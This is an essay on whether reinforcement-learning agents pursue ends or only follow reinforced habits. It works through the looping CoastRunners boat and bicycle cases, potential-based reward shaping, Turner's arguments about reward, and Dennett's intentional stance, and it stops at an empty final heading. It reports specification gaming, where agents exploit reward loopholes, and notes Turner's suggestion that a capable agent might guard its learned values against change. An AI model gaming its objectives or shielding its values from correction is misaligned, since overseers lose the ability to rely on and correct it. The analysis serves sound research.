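# Whether agents trained by reward have ends or only reinforced dispositions

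## Looping agents and the question they raise

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a game or a simulation. After an action, the training process receives a number, called the reward, and uses it to change how the agent will act in future. Researchers have used this method to train programs to play backgammon and Go, and to keep a simulated glider inside a column of rising air.

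People who work on these systems usually describe them in terms of purpose. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes reward as defining the agent's goal, and maximising total reward over the long run as its only objective. This may be a convenient way to describe an optimisation procedure, or some agents may literally pursue something. The two possibilities are hard to tell apart when an agent does what its designers hoped for, so the discussion often turns to agents that learned something else.

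### Two loops

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated bicycle to balance and then to ride to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. Designers add this kind of extra reward for apparent progress, called a shaping reward, because an agent rewarded only on arrival may wander for a very long time without learning anything. According to a quotation in Klassen's (2016) seminar slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the bicycle "drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters around the starting point". On each lap it earned reward while heading towards the goal and was not punished while heading away.

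The better-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent the company trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the point of the game to be finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way.

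Does this boat want to hit targets? Someone watching it might naturally say "it just wants points", and someone else might reply "it is just doing what training reinforced". Deciding between these views requires some idea of what the training does.

### How reward changes an agent

An agent's policy is the trained rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In general, the policy gives a probability for each available action in each situation. Training changes the policy to increase the return, the sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. A discount rate γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 sets how much less. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^(k−1). With γ near 0 only the next reward matters, and with γ near 1 distant rewards matter almost as much as near ones.

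In the simplest kind of training, the agent keeps a table with one number for every pair of situation and action. Each number is an estimate of the return that will follow, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest number. After each step, the training process adds the reward just received to the discounted estimate for the next step, and moves the old estimate a small fraction of the way towards that sum. Randløv and Alstrøm used Sarsa, an algorithm from this family. Other algorithms adjust the policy directly, and modern systems replace the table with a neural network, but in all of them reward affects behaviour by changing stored parameters.

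An agent that uses such stored values or tendencies to choose its actions is model-free. A model-based agent predicts the results of its actions and chooses based on those predictions. Sutton and Barto explain that when the world changes, a model-free agent has to return to a situation, act in it, possibly many times, and experience the consequences before its choice there changes, while a model-based agent can revise its choices everywhere as soon as its model changes. They relate this difference to psychology's distinction between goal-directed behaviour and habit, where a habit is an action that a situation triggers regardless of what the outcome is now worth.

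### The loop course

The loop course is a very small, exact version of the boat's situation. A boat starts at a junction and can take either of two routes, each four steps long. The loop brings it back to the junction and gives a reward of 1 on the fourth step, from a target that is always back in place for the next lap. The channel leads to the finish, where the boat gets a reward of 10 on the fourth step and the race ends.

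The first target comes four steps ahead, so it counts for γ³. Each later target comes four steps after the one before, so endless looping is worth γ³ + γ⁷ + γ¹¹ + …, which sums to γ³/(1 − γ⁴). Finishing at once is worth 10γ³.

| Discount rate | Looping for ever | Finishing at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 24.6 | 9.7 |
| 0.974 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 7.3 |

The switch comes where 1/(1 − γ⁴) equals 10, which makes γ⁴ 0.9 and γ about 0.974. The boat, the water and the targets are the same in the top and bottom rows, so whether circling is the best thing to do depends on a single parameter of the training objective, γ.

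Looping for a while and then finishing never beats both looping forever and going straight to the finish, because the boat faces the same choice each time it returns to the junction. A time limit would change this. In a race of 100 steps with no discounting, the best plan is to loop 24 times and then finish, which earns a total of 34. Looping throughout earns 25, and going straight to the finish earns 10. A policy would need access to the clock to follow the best plan.

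An agent need not learn the best behaviour. Suppose the model-free table starts with every estimate at zero, and the discount rate is 0.9, at which finishing is clearly better. If the boat happens to take the loop first, hitting the target raises the estimate for the last step of the loop. Some of that value passes back to the third step on the second lap, to the second step on the third lap, and to the choice at the junction on the fourth. The loop then has the higher estimate at the junction, because the boat has never been to the finish and the estimate for it is still zero. Unless the agent sometimes tries other actions at random, it will circle for ever, for a discounted return of 2.1 instead of 7.3.

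A loop can be the best behaviour available to an agent or merely the first one that earned reward, and the boat's path would look the same in either case. OpenAI's boat seems closer to the first case, since it scored higher than it could have by racing normally, though this doesn't show that its policy was the best possible.

### Shaping rewards that cannot make a loop pay

The bicycle's trouble has a known remedy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked when a designer can add extra reward without changing which policies are optimal. Their answer starts by giving every state s of the environment a number Φ(s), its potential. The numbers can be anything, for instance higher for states closer to the goal. For a move from state s to state s′, the extra reward is then

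F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem is that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies exactly as it was. The reason becomes visible when one adds up the extra reward along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, discounting as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel, leaving only the first and last terms. Without discounting, a path that returns to its starting state earns a total of zero from F. With discounting, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero on a path that never ends, and it is zero on a path that reaches the finish if the designer gives that state a potential of zero. Either way the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent gets the same extra amount whatever it does, so the extra reward gives it no reason to do one thing over another.

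Klassen works through a small version of the bicycle example. An agent moves along a short row of states towards a goal with a reward of 100, and each ordinary step has a reward of -1. A designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives -1, so the agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and back, and it can repeat this without limit. In the potential-based version, a step back also subtracts the 3 that the step forward added, so the same round trip loses 2.

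The same treatment can apply to the boat on the loop course. The state just before the target gets a potential of −1, and every other state gets 0. Hitting the target still gives a reward of 1, but the step that brings the boat into position now gives a penalty of γ. Discounted to the start of the lap, the reward and the penalty are both γ³, so they cancel and the loop is worth nothing. At a discount rate of 0.99, the boat does best by finishing, which is worth 9.7.

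Ng and colleagues also prove a converse result: extra reward that is not potential-based may make the wrong policy optimal, unless the designer knows something more about the environment. Such reward does not always cause harm. For example, the original target reward on the loop course is harmless at a discount rate of 0.9.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a learner given a potential-based reward makes the same updates throughout training as one that never receives the reward but starts with the potentials in its table of value estimates. Such a reward therefore works like an initial guess about which states are valuable. The bicycle's reward for heading towards the goal, by contrast, made circling rewarding in itself.

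*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind article on agents that satisfy the letter of an objective but miss its point, puts the boat in the same class as the bicycle. It describes the targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based and so changed the optimal policy from racing to circling. OpenAI describes the points for targets as simply the game's score, which the researchers had assumed would go along with finishing. The two descriptions are compatible, and I think they differ only in emphasis. Whether a reward is "shaping" or "the real thing" depends on what the designers were after, since the training process receives the same number either way.

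### What the optimum leaves open

Krakovna and colleagues point out that the looping boat is a success for someone developing learning algorithms, because the algorithm found a novel way to do well on its objective. For someone who wanted a boat race it is a failure, which the researchers blame on the task specification rather than the algorithm. Both verdicts depend on standards that people set, so they leave open whether the boat has an end of its own.

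Circling is optimal for target hits, but that doesn't show that the boat is after them, because a policy is never optimal for only one reward. Sutton and Barto note, in discussing attempts to infer a reward from behaviour, that the same policy can be optimal under many rewards, including one that is the same for everything. On the loop course, endless circling is also optimal if the reward is 1 for each return to the junction and 0 for finishing, or if it is −10 for finishing and 0 for everything else. A boat that wanted target hits, one that wanted to be at the junction and one that wanted to avoid the finish could all circle in the same way, as could a boat that wanted nothing and followed a table with four entries, one for each position on the loop.

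A final end is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental end is something it pursues as a means to something else. A reinforced disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain situations, strengthened because reward followed it. An agent can have one without pursuing anything. If target hits are a final end for the CoastRunners boat, it steers into the lagoon because hits happen there, and no further end explains the steering. If they are an instrumental end, it steers there because hits raise the score, for example, and it would leave the targets alone if the score came some other way. If the boat has only a reinforced disposition, a certain arrangement of the screen triggers a certain turn, and its training explains why.

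The designers' intentions do not settle which of these is right. They may have meant the targets as a means to reaching the finish, but the targets can still be final ends for the agent. Sutton and Barto offer a parallel in animals, which cannot directly assess the nutritional value of most foods and so evolved to seek certain tastes. Someone who loves sweet things does not usually love them as a means to nourishment.

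"The agent" is also ambiguous. It can mean the learner, the whole system whose parameters training is still updating, or a frozen policy, whose parameters no longer change. Suppose that on the loop course, at a discount rate of 0.99, the target stops giving reward. A frozen policy that reads its actions off the finished table keeps circling forever, because nothing in it registers the missing reward. The learner also keeps circling at first, but each lap lowers its estimate for the loop. Once that estimate falls below the 9.7 it has stored for finishing, it heads for the finish, assuming it has tried finishing often enough to estimate the value accurately. "The boat wants target hits" might be a claim about the rule that steers the boat through a single race or about the process that revises the rule over many races, and evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the other.

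A frozen policy can still include a model of the course and plan with it, changing direction during a race when it observes a blocked channel, even though its parameters stay fixed. Freezing stops further reward from changing those parameters, but it does not by itself turn the policy into a set of habits. Someone who thinks that reward only ever strengthens tendencies to act will say that neither the learner nor the frozen policy wants anything, however well they steer.

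## The view that there are only reinforced dispositions

On the deflationary view, an agent trained by reward has only reinforced dispositions and no ends. Someone who holds this view can accept every fact about the CoastRunners boat, including how well it times its laps, but they reject the inference from "reward for target hits made the boat circle" to "the boat circles for the sake of target hits".

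### A robot that shoots at blue

In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), Scott Alexander describes a robot with a camera and a laser on a turret. Its program makes it roll forward a set distance, sweep the camera around and compute the average colour of the image. When the blue component passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires at the part of the scene that looked blue and moves on. An onlooker would say it exists to destroy blue things. They might guess that it is a surgical robot that kills cancer cells marked with a blue dye, or that the Department of Homeland Security built it to fight terrorists in blue uniforms.

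Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. On every visit, the robot ignores the projector and fires through the hologram, although destroying the projector would get rid of the blue. Next he imagines someone fitting a colour-inverting lens over the robot's camera, so that yellow things look blue. The robot doesn't resist unless the person fitting the lens is wearing blue, and afterwards it shoots at yellow things.

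The robot could have an end and still be fooled, just as a hunter who shoots at a decoy still wants a duck. But Alexander also gives the robot a side module with human-level intelligence and teaches the module exactly what a hologram projector is. The robot keeps firing at the hologram because nothing connects the module's knowledge to the laser, whereas a hunter who finds out about the decoy stops shooting at it.

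One could still attribute a goal to the robot by describing it more carefully, as minimising whatever its current visual system registers as blue, except for holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve, which means adding terms to a formula until it passes through every data point but fails to predict new ones. He calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", because it carries out its program without trying to make any quantity larger or smaller. If the Department wanted to destroy terrorists, writing the code did not give the robot that goal.

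This diagnosis fits the boat less neatly. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the boat to circle in a lagoon, so the deflationist can't say that circling was the makers' goal and has to explain it entirely by what happened in training.

A bigger difference is that Alexander can stipulate that his robot's program contains nothing else, whereas nobody wrote the boat's policy line by line. In a comment on Alexander's essay, Wei Dai imagines a second robot that behaves like the first. It represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and assigns negative value to blue cells. It also fires at the hologram, but because its model of the world is wrong. To extend Alexander's verdict to a trained agent, the deflationist needs a reason to think training produces something like Alexander's robot rather than Wei Dai's.

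### One step of training

Proponents of this view usually argue from how reward changes a policy. Policy-gradient methods are the clearest example, because they adjust the probabilities of actions without first building a table of values.

Suppose that a training race on the loop course lasts only four steps, so that the boat chooses a route once, and that there is no discounting. The return is then 1 for the loop and 10 for the channel. The policy stores a preference score h for each route and turns the scores into probabilities:

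probability of the loop = e^h(loop) / (e^h(loop) + e^h(channel)).

Both scores start at 0, so each route has a probability of 0.5. After each race, the training process changes both scores. Slides for a University of Edinburgh course on reinforcement learning give the rule for a single choice like this one. In words, it is:

- for the route taken, add learning rate × (return − baseline) × (1 − its probability);
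- for the other route, subtract learning rate × (return − baseline) × its probability.

The baseline is an average of past returns. Leave it at zero for now and let the learning rate be 0.1. If the boat happens to take the loop and hits the target, the scores become

loop: 0 + 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05

channel: 0 − 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = −0.05

and the probability of looping rises from 0.50 to about 0.525. If the boat loops again in the next race, it rises to about 0.549.

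This update uses a situation (the junction), an act (turning into the loop) and a number (1). It makes the act a little more likely in that situation. It has no term for the target or for the 10 that the boat would have received in the channel. The arithmetic would have been the same if the 1 had come from a bug in the scoring code.

According to the deflationist, the boat turns into the loop because reward followed that turn in the past, and the targets it has yet to hit play no part in the explanation. In 1898 the psychologist Edward Thorndike gave much the same explanation of how cats learned to escape from puzzle boxes. A cat claws all over the box until it happens to catch the string or loop that opens the door. Success "stamps in" that movement, and after many trials the cat makes it at once.

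The training process reinforces an act only when the act does better than usual, so it is only roughly right that reward strengthens whatever came before it. If the scores start even again, but with a baseline of 5.5 (the average return after one race on each route), a boat that takes the loop gets a reward of 1, which is 4.5 below the baseline. The loop's score then falls by 0.225, the channel's rises by the same amount, and the probability of looping drops to about 0.39, even though the boat hit the target. This doesn't harm the deflationary view, since a running average is just one more number.

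### Reward and what the agent pursues

Many people who work on reinforcement learning start from a very different view. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the reward hypothesis among the field's dogmas. The hypothesis is that one can think of all goals and purposes as the maximisation of a reward signal. Even if this is true, it is a claim about how to describe goals, so it doesn't imply that an agent trained with some reward has that reward as its goal.

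Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues against this inference. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He thinks training usually won't produce one, because reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", meaning that it makes some computations more likely to run in future. These need not be computations about reward.

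His main illustration is someone who goes out for pizza with friends. The first bite triggers reward in the brain, which then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. These might include the thoughts that it will be fun to see friends and that the pizza shop is nearby, and a routine for taking out one's wallet at a cash register. None of them is about reward. If the person had instead been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", the brain would have strengthened that thought, and the person would have become a little more like a reward optimizer. So reward-seeking can develop, but it does so most directly from decisions that reward already motivates.

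Turner makes the same point about a machine. A person trains an AI to put rubbish in a bin, pressing a reward button each time it succeeds. Later the AI works out what the button does. Turner questions why it would then try to press the button. Pressing it would reinforce button-pressing, but so far training has reinforced recognising rubbish, grabbing it and putting it away. Turner also asks why, if the training took place in a blue room, we should expect the AI to have learned "put rubbish away if that leads to reward" rather than "put rubbish away if that leads to the wall being blue".

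Turner argues that selecting policies that get a lot of reward need not produce policies that aim at reward. He compares training to evolution. Natural selection favoured organisms with high inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they pass on, directly and through relatives, but it did not produce organisms that try to maximise this quantity. He adds that selection for reward is equally selection for anything that always comes with reward. If an agent gets reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

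The boat is an example of this. It earned points by hitting targets, so training that favoured points favoured target hits just as much.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was sceptical in comments on Turner's essay. He argues that an agent that understands its situation well will tend to get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so he expects training to favour reward-seeking over time. He thinks an agent would learn to care about the task instead only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice, which he considers an extremely strong condition. This objection is strongest for capable agents rewarded by fallible human judges, because they can often gain by working out what the judge will like. It is much weaker for the boat, whose game awarded points by fixed rules.

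In a note added in 2023, Turner limits his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods. He also accepts that some algorithms, under certain conditions, are guaranteed to find the policy that gets the most reward. Value iteration, for example, passes value back from state to state, as in the loop course's table, until a large reward anywhere affects choices everywhere. He says that if people learned this way, and drugs on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, everyone would end up travelling there to take them. But real agents can't explore that thoroughly, and an agent that tried every action would soon kill itself.

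Turner supports the deflationist's claim that being trained by reward doesn't make reward an agent's end, but not the further claim that trained agents have no ends. On his account, training can strengthen computations that run in a wide range of situations and steer the agent towards futures in which the rubbish has been put away. He expects an intelligent agent of this kind to refuse to press its reward button, because pressing it would change what the agent cares about and leave the rubbish where it was. Such an agent protects its concern for rubbish, unlike Alexander's robot, which lets people put lenses on its camera.

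Turner's argument counts against the idea that the boat wants the reward number, but not against the idea that it wants to hit targets. Turner has since stressed that seeking reward for its own sake differs from exploiting a loophole in a task.

### The argument from economy

The deflationist gets from "training need not produce ends" to "the boat has no ends" by appealing to parsimony. If triggered habits explain everything the boat does, a desire to hit targets explains nothing more, and there is no reason to believe the boat has one.

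This is convincing for a small enough agent. The frozen four-entry table that could steer the boat around the loop predicts every turn the boat will make, whether or not a target is there. "The boat wants to hit the target" predicts the circling well enough while the target is there, but fails once the target is gone, unless one adds that the boat hasn't noticed. An observer can always add something like this, but each addition makes the supposed desire look more like Alexander's overfitted curve.

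In *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*, Turner (2023) similarly prefers to call the trained system a "policy", at least until someone knows how it works. He compares calling it an "agent" to a detective randomly calling one of the suspects "criminal". Researchers were already using the word "agent" in 1995, before deep learning, so it can't reflect any discovery about what goes on inside modern networks. But he leaves open whether trained policies are in fact agents. If someone found that a policy chose its actions by searching a few moves ahead for, say, the largest predicted number of diamonds, he would call that computation agentic. He leans towards thinking that reinforcement learning can combine a network's existing abilities into the pursuit of goals.

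One could argue that a habit can also be an intention. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, compare the behaviour of model-free agents to "System 1", or fast, automatic human thinking, and so credit them with a kind of intentionality even though they don't plan. The deflationist can answer that being fast and automatic is not enough for intentionality. A driver who brakes at a red light without thinking is still trying to get somewhere, and that aim gives the braking its purpose. Someone who flinches at a loud noise also reacts quickly and automatically, but usually not in order to achieve anything. If the boat has only habits, it has no aim like the driver's to give its turns a purpose.

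The argument from economy is weakest in its assumption that reinforced dispositions are enough to explain the behaviour. A table of four entries is enough when the course never changes. But if the target can be in any of 100 places and the boat in any of another 100, the table needs 10,000 entries, while "steer towards the target" is still one short rule. And if the boat steers correctly in combinations of positions that never came up in training, entries strengthened one at a time can't explain it, because training never changed the entries for those combinations.

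The deflationist will say that habits generalise, so a response learned in one situation carries over to similar ones. This is true of neural networks, where, as Turner notes, an update made in one situation generally affects behaviour in all of them. But the deflationist must still explain what makes the situations similar. If they are similar because the boat's turn leads to the target in each, then the explanation by habit relies on the outcome it was meant to leave out.

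### A simple rule that can build a planner

The argument from the update rule has the same problem. Even if an update uses only a situation, an act and a number, it can strengthen something that represents outcomes.

The loop course can show this exactly. The boat from the worked example, here called the table boat, stores one score for each route. A second boat, the map boat, has a small map that correctly lists what lies on each route. It stores one weight for target hits and one for reaching the finish, and it scores each route by adding up the weights of whatever the map lists there. Both weights start at 0. The map boat takes the loop and gets a return of 1, and the training process applies the policy-gradient rule with the same learning rate and no baseline. The weight for target hits rises by 0.05, the weight for the finish falls by 0.05, and the probability of looping goes from 0.50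 to about 0.525.

These are the same numbers as before, and will stay the same as long as both boats train on this course and make the same choices. Suppose they keep looping until the numbers reach 2 and −2, and then someone swaps the target and the finish and updates the map.

| | Probability of taking the loop, original course | Probability of taking the loop after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Table boat | 0.98 | 0.98 |
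| Map boat | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The table boat continues into the loop, where the target used to be, while the map boat immediately goes to the target's new position without any new reward. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the update rule or from watching the boats train, because both were the same for the two boats.

The map boat had its map from the start, but model-free training can also produce something similar. Suppose that the rewarded route changes now and then without warning, and that the policy is a network with a memory that receives its own recent actions and rewards as input. Policies that switch routes after a few unrewarded attempts get the most reward in these races, so training favours them. Such a network can still adjust to a change in what is rewarded after its parameters are frozen, even though every update that shaped it only raised or lowered the probability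 of an act. Researchers have also found evidence of planning inside a trained game-playing network.

A deflationist can respond in two ways. The more modest is to accept that training can produce planners but ask for evidence that it has done so in a given case. The boat's path around the lagoon doesn't show whether its network contains anything like a map, so habits remain the default explanation until someone examines the network or tests the boat on a changed course. This seems reasonable, but it makes the deflationary view a presumption about particular agents, which evidence could overturn, rather than a claim based on the nature of reward.

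The other response is that the map boat also has only reinforced dispositions. This is true, because its weight for target hits is a disposition to choose whichever route it predicts will lead to a target, and reward strengthened that disposition. But a disposition to do whatever one predicts will bring about an outcome is at least a large part of what people mean by pursuing that outcome. If "disposition" includes this, an agent that has only dispositions may still have ends.

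### Whether people have ends either

People also learn from reward. Turner thinks they acquire many of their values, such as caring about dogs, through a process like deep reinforcement learning. If the boat's history of reinforcement shows that it wants nothing, the same reasoning seems to apply to someone who came to love pizza by eating it.

Some deflationists may accept this. Alexander's robot opens a series of essays on treating people as behaviour-executors. He plans to discuss eliminativism, the view that some ordinary mental terms such as "desire" don't refer to anything real, and to explain why people feel as though they have goals. The view is consistent, but it makes the claim about the boat much less interesting. If nobody wants anything, the boat doesn't want to hit targets, but a human racer doesn't want to win either. One could still ask whether the boat stands in the same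 relation to targets as the racer does to winning, which is more or less the original question.

Most deflationists will probably want to find a difference between people and boats. They could argue that human ends don't come from reinforcement. In his comments on Turner's essay, Christiano says that human brains seem to do a lot besides search for policies that get high reward. He mentions people's fear of death and their desire for their children to succeed, which don't seem to fit the theory that all human desires come from reinforcement. He was questioning how much humans can tell us about AI systems, but deflationists can use the same point. It fits Thorndike's hungry cats, which wanted the food outside the box before they had learned anything about the door. Reinforcement only taught them how to get to the food, whereas the boat had no desire for targets before its training began.

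This is probably the deflationist's best answer, but the cat's hunger came from evolution, which no more aims at an outcome than the policy-gradient update does. Variants that left more descendants became more common, and the result was animals that want food. The comparison with evolution therefore shows that selecting for reward need not produce an agent that wants reward, but also that a process without aims can produce creatures that have them.

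The other candidate is something in how people work now, whatever its origin. One reader commented on Alexander's essay that humans have structure the robot lacks, which lets them ask themselves what they really want and defer to a wiser version of themselves for the answer. A less demanding suggestion is that people can stop doing something once they learn that its result is worthless. A deflationist who takes this view can hold that humans have ends and still deny that a four-entry table has any. But they then have to say which structure matters, and whether an agent must have it internally or only behave as though it did.

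## The view that the right pattern of behaviour is enough

Several philosophers hold that an agent has an end if it behaves in the right way across a wide enough range of circumstances. If they are right, "ends or only dispositions" is a false choice. Even if a deflationist is right that the CoastRunners boat has only dispositions that reward has strengthened, the boat could still want to hit targets, because wanting to hit them would consist in having certain dispositions.

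### Predicting with beliefs and desires

The best-known view of this kind is Daniel Dennett's. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. Taking the physical stance means working from its material and the laws of physics, as a cook does in predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Taking the design stance means assuming that it will work the way its designers meant it to. That is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Taking the intentional stance means treating it as a rational agent, and a prediction of this kind has four steps:

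1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose. Mostly this means crediting it with the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available.
3. Work out what it ought to desire, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further its desires in the light of its beliefs.

Dennett calls anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way an intentional system, and he claims that having beliefs and desires consists only in being such a system. The predictions need not be exact. A chess player usually has many legal moves but perhaps half a dozen worth considering, so assuming that the player wants to win rules out most moves without showing which one the player will choose.

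If we assume that the CoastRunners boat wants to win the race, as a racing boat ought to, steps 3 and 4 wrongly predict that it will head for the finish. An observer who sees it circling and supposes instead that it wants target hits predicts its behaviour much better. This attribution also goes beyond a list of the boat's movements, which records only which way it turned and when. It implies further predictions, any of which could turn out false: the boat will steer back to the targets from wherever it ends up if another boat knocks it sideways, wait for a target to reappear if it is early, and follow the targets if someone moves them.

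But a rule extracted from the list, such as "keep going round in a circle of this size", is a better competitor. On an ordinary lap, the rule and the attribution predict the same turns.

### Lecterns, Martians and thermostats

Dennett considers whether his definition applies to everything. The lectern in his lecture room could be described as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Such an agent would stay put, as the lectern does. He excludes the lectern because these beliefs and desires were chosen to fit behaviour that everyone could already predict, so attributing them to it adds no predictive power.

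This seems to make having beliefs depend on how much the observer knows. Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians who know enough physics to predict everything people do from the movements of particles. To them, people would be like thermostats. Dennett replies that these Martians would miss something real. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers move when he orders 500 shares of General Motors, but they would not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and affected the market in the same way.

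He adds a prediction contest between the Martian and an Earthling. The Earthling overhears a woman's side of a phone call and gathers that someone is coming home within the hour, bringing the boss to dinner and picking up wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop outside within the hour and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but has to calculate the whole journey, including how the driver brakes at an intersection to avoid a collision. The Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian because the Earthling made no such calculation.

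So the observer is free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it works is an objective matter. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett later connected this to compression, arguing that a pattern exists in data if the data can be described more briefly than by listing them item by item, even if nobody has thought of that description.

An engineer who has the boat's trained network and the game's code is in the Martians' position, able to compute every turn without thinking about targets. She misses a pattern of Dennett's kind only if the boat would also have hit targets from many different positions, by many different turns. If the policy produces one path around the lagoon and fails to hit targets from other positions, she misses very little.

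Dennett counts a thermostat as an intentional system, but as about the poorest possible example. Crediting it with even half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, is too generous, because with a different sensor and output the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Each addition to the device, such as eyes that can recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography or the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer, would reduce the number of other jobs it could do and make its states more definitely about heat and this room. Dennett sees no point on this scale at which real belief begins.

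The boat in the previous section that steers by a table is close to the thermostat's end of the scale. The same table could steer a floor polisher around four corners, so there is little reason to say that its entries are about targets. A boat that recognises targets from any angle, predicts when they will reappear and allows for other boats would be further from the thermostat.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a sharper test, which is whether a desire explains a group of behaviours that no single mechanism does. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical or physiological explanation covers just those behaviours. "It wants food" does cover them, and lets us make predictions we otherwise couldn't. A thermostat closes its switch by the same mechanism every time, so a desire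 for warmth would group together nothing that the mechanism doesn't already. By this test, we also don't need a desire to explain a boat that hits targets using one fixed turning routine.

A large enough table could in principle produce any pattern of behaviour, and many people would deny that a table wants anything. But the table needed grows very quickly. With three movable targets in the lagoon instead of one, the 10,000 situations of the previous section become 100 million. A network with far fewer parameters can steer well in all of them only by exploiting something they have in common. Dennett therefore thinks that his criterion, although it refers only to behaviour, greatly restricts what the inside of a versatile system can be like. He still has to give a giant table and a compact network the same verdict if they would act alike in every situation. Someone who finds this unacceptable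 needs an account based partly on the agent's internal workings.

### Desire as a disposition

Dennett also describes how a follower of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner would explain the stance's success. On this account, "he wants ice cream" is shorthand for saying that the results of eating ice cream have reinforced the man in the past and left him with a propensity to do things that get him more. Dennett objects that this would explain very little about how the man's internal machinery regulates such propensities. He doesn't suggest that it would show the man wants nothing.

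Others have tried to say which dispositions make up a desire. In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker proposes that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. Michael Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) distinguishes beliefs from desires by how they respond to evidence. If someone who believes the target is in the lagoon sees that it isn't there, the belief tends to disappear, while a desire to hit the target tends to remain and disposes them to go and find it.

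The map boat of the previous section has a map that changes with the course, like a belief, and a weight for target hits that stays the same, like a desire. No part of the table boat works like a belief that could be corrected while a desire remained. So a dispositionalist doesn't have to attribute desires to every reinforced agent, and can agree with the deflationist that the table boat has none while holding that the map boat does.

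Stalnaker defines belief and desire in terms of each other. This is awkward because almost any behaviour would serve almost any desire, given the right false beliefs. For example, one can say that the circling boat wants to finish the race, as long as one adds that it believes the finish is just around the next bend.

### Persistence and plasticity

An older tradition avoids beliefs and desires. From the 1940s, with thermostats and target-seeking missiles in mind, philosophers and scientists tried to define having a goal in a way that would cover both machines and animals. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes how Ernest Nagel defended this "system-property" view against two others. One ties goals to an agent's intentions, so it doesn't cover tadpoles turning into frogs. The other ties them to an evolved program, so it would count the knee reflex as goal-directed.

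Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, states the two central conditions. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches the outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances within a certain range and so stays on course. A falcon meets both conditions because it reaches prey from anywhere in a field and adjusts its flight when the prey moves. So does the regulation of water in human blood, an example from Nagel. A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any point on the side is a problem for this account. Nagel added a further condition to exclude processes that simply follow from a physical law, but Okasha calls this condition somewhat obscure.

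On this account, a system's goal depends on how it works now, not on its history or its designers' intentions. Tugby cites Rosenblueth and Wiener's example of a weapon that turns out, against its designer's wishes, to be organised to kill innocent people. The boat is a milder case of a system organised towards something its designers did not want.

The goal of a behaviour can also differ from its function. Okasha discusses Larry Wright's example of plankton that move up and down in the water during the day. Experiments with artificial lights can show that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, but the behaviour evolved because of a benefit correlated with light. Wright thought this benefit was oxygen, while Okasha thinks it is more likely to be avoiding predators.

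In reinforcement learning, these conditions give different results for the learner and the frozen policy. Over many races, the learner compensates for changes in where reward comes from, so it is plastic and persistent with respect to reward. Within one race, a frozen policy that steers by its observed position may be plastic and persistent with respect to target hits, but it can't be with respect to reward if nothing it observes depends on reward.

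Nagel wanted a behavioural definition because people can't see the program that controls an organism but can reliably judge whether it has a goal. Okasha thinks this confuses what makes something goal-directed with how we can tell that it is. Likewise, the boat's behaviour could be the best available evidence of what it wants without being what wanting consists in.

### What the boat would have done

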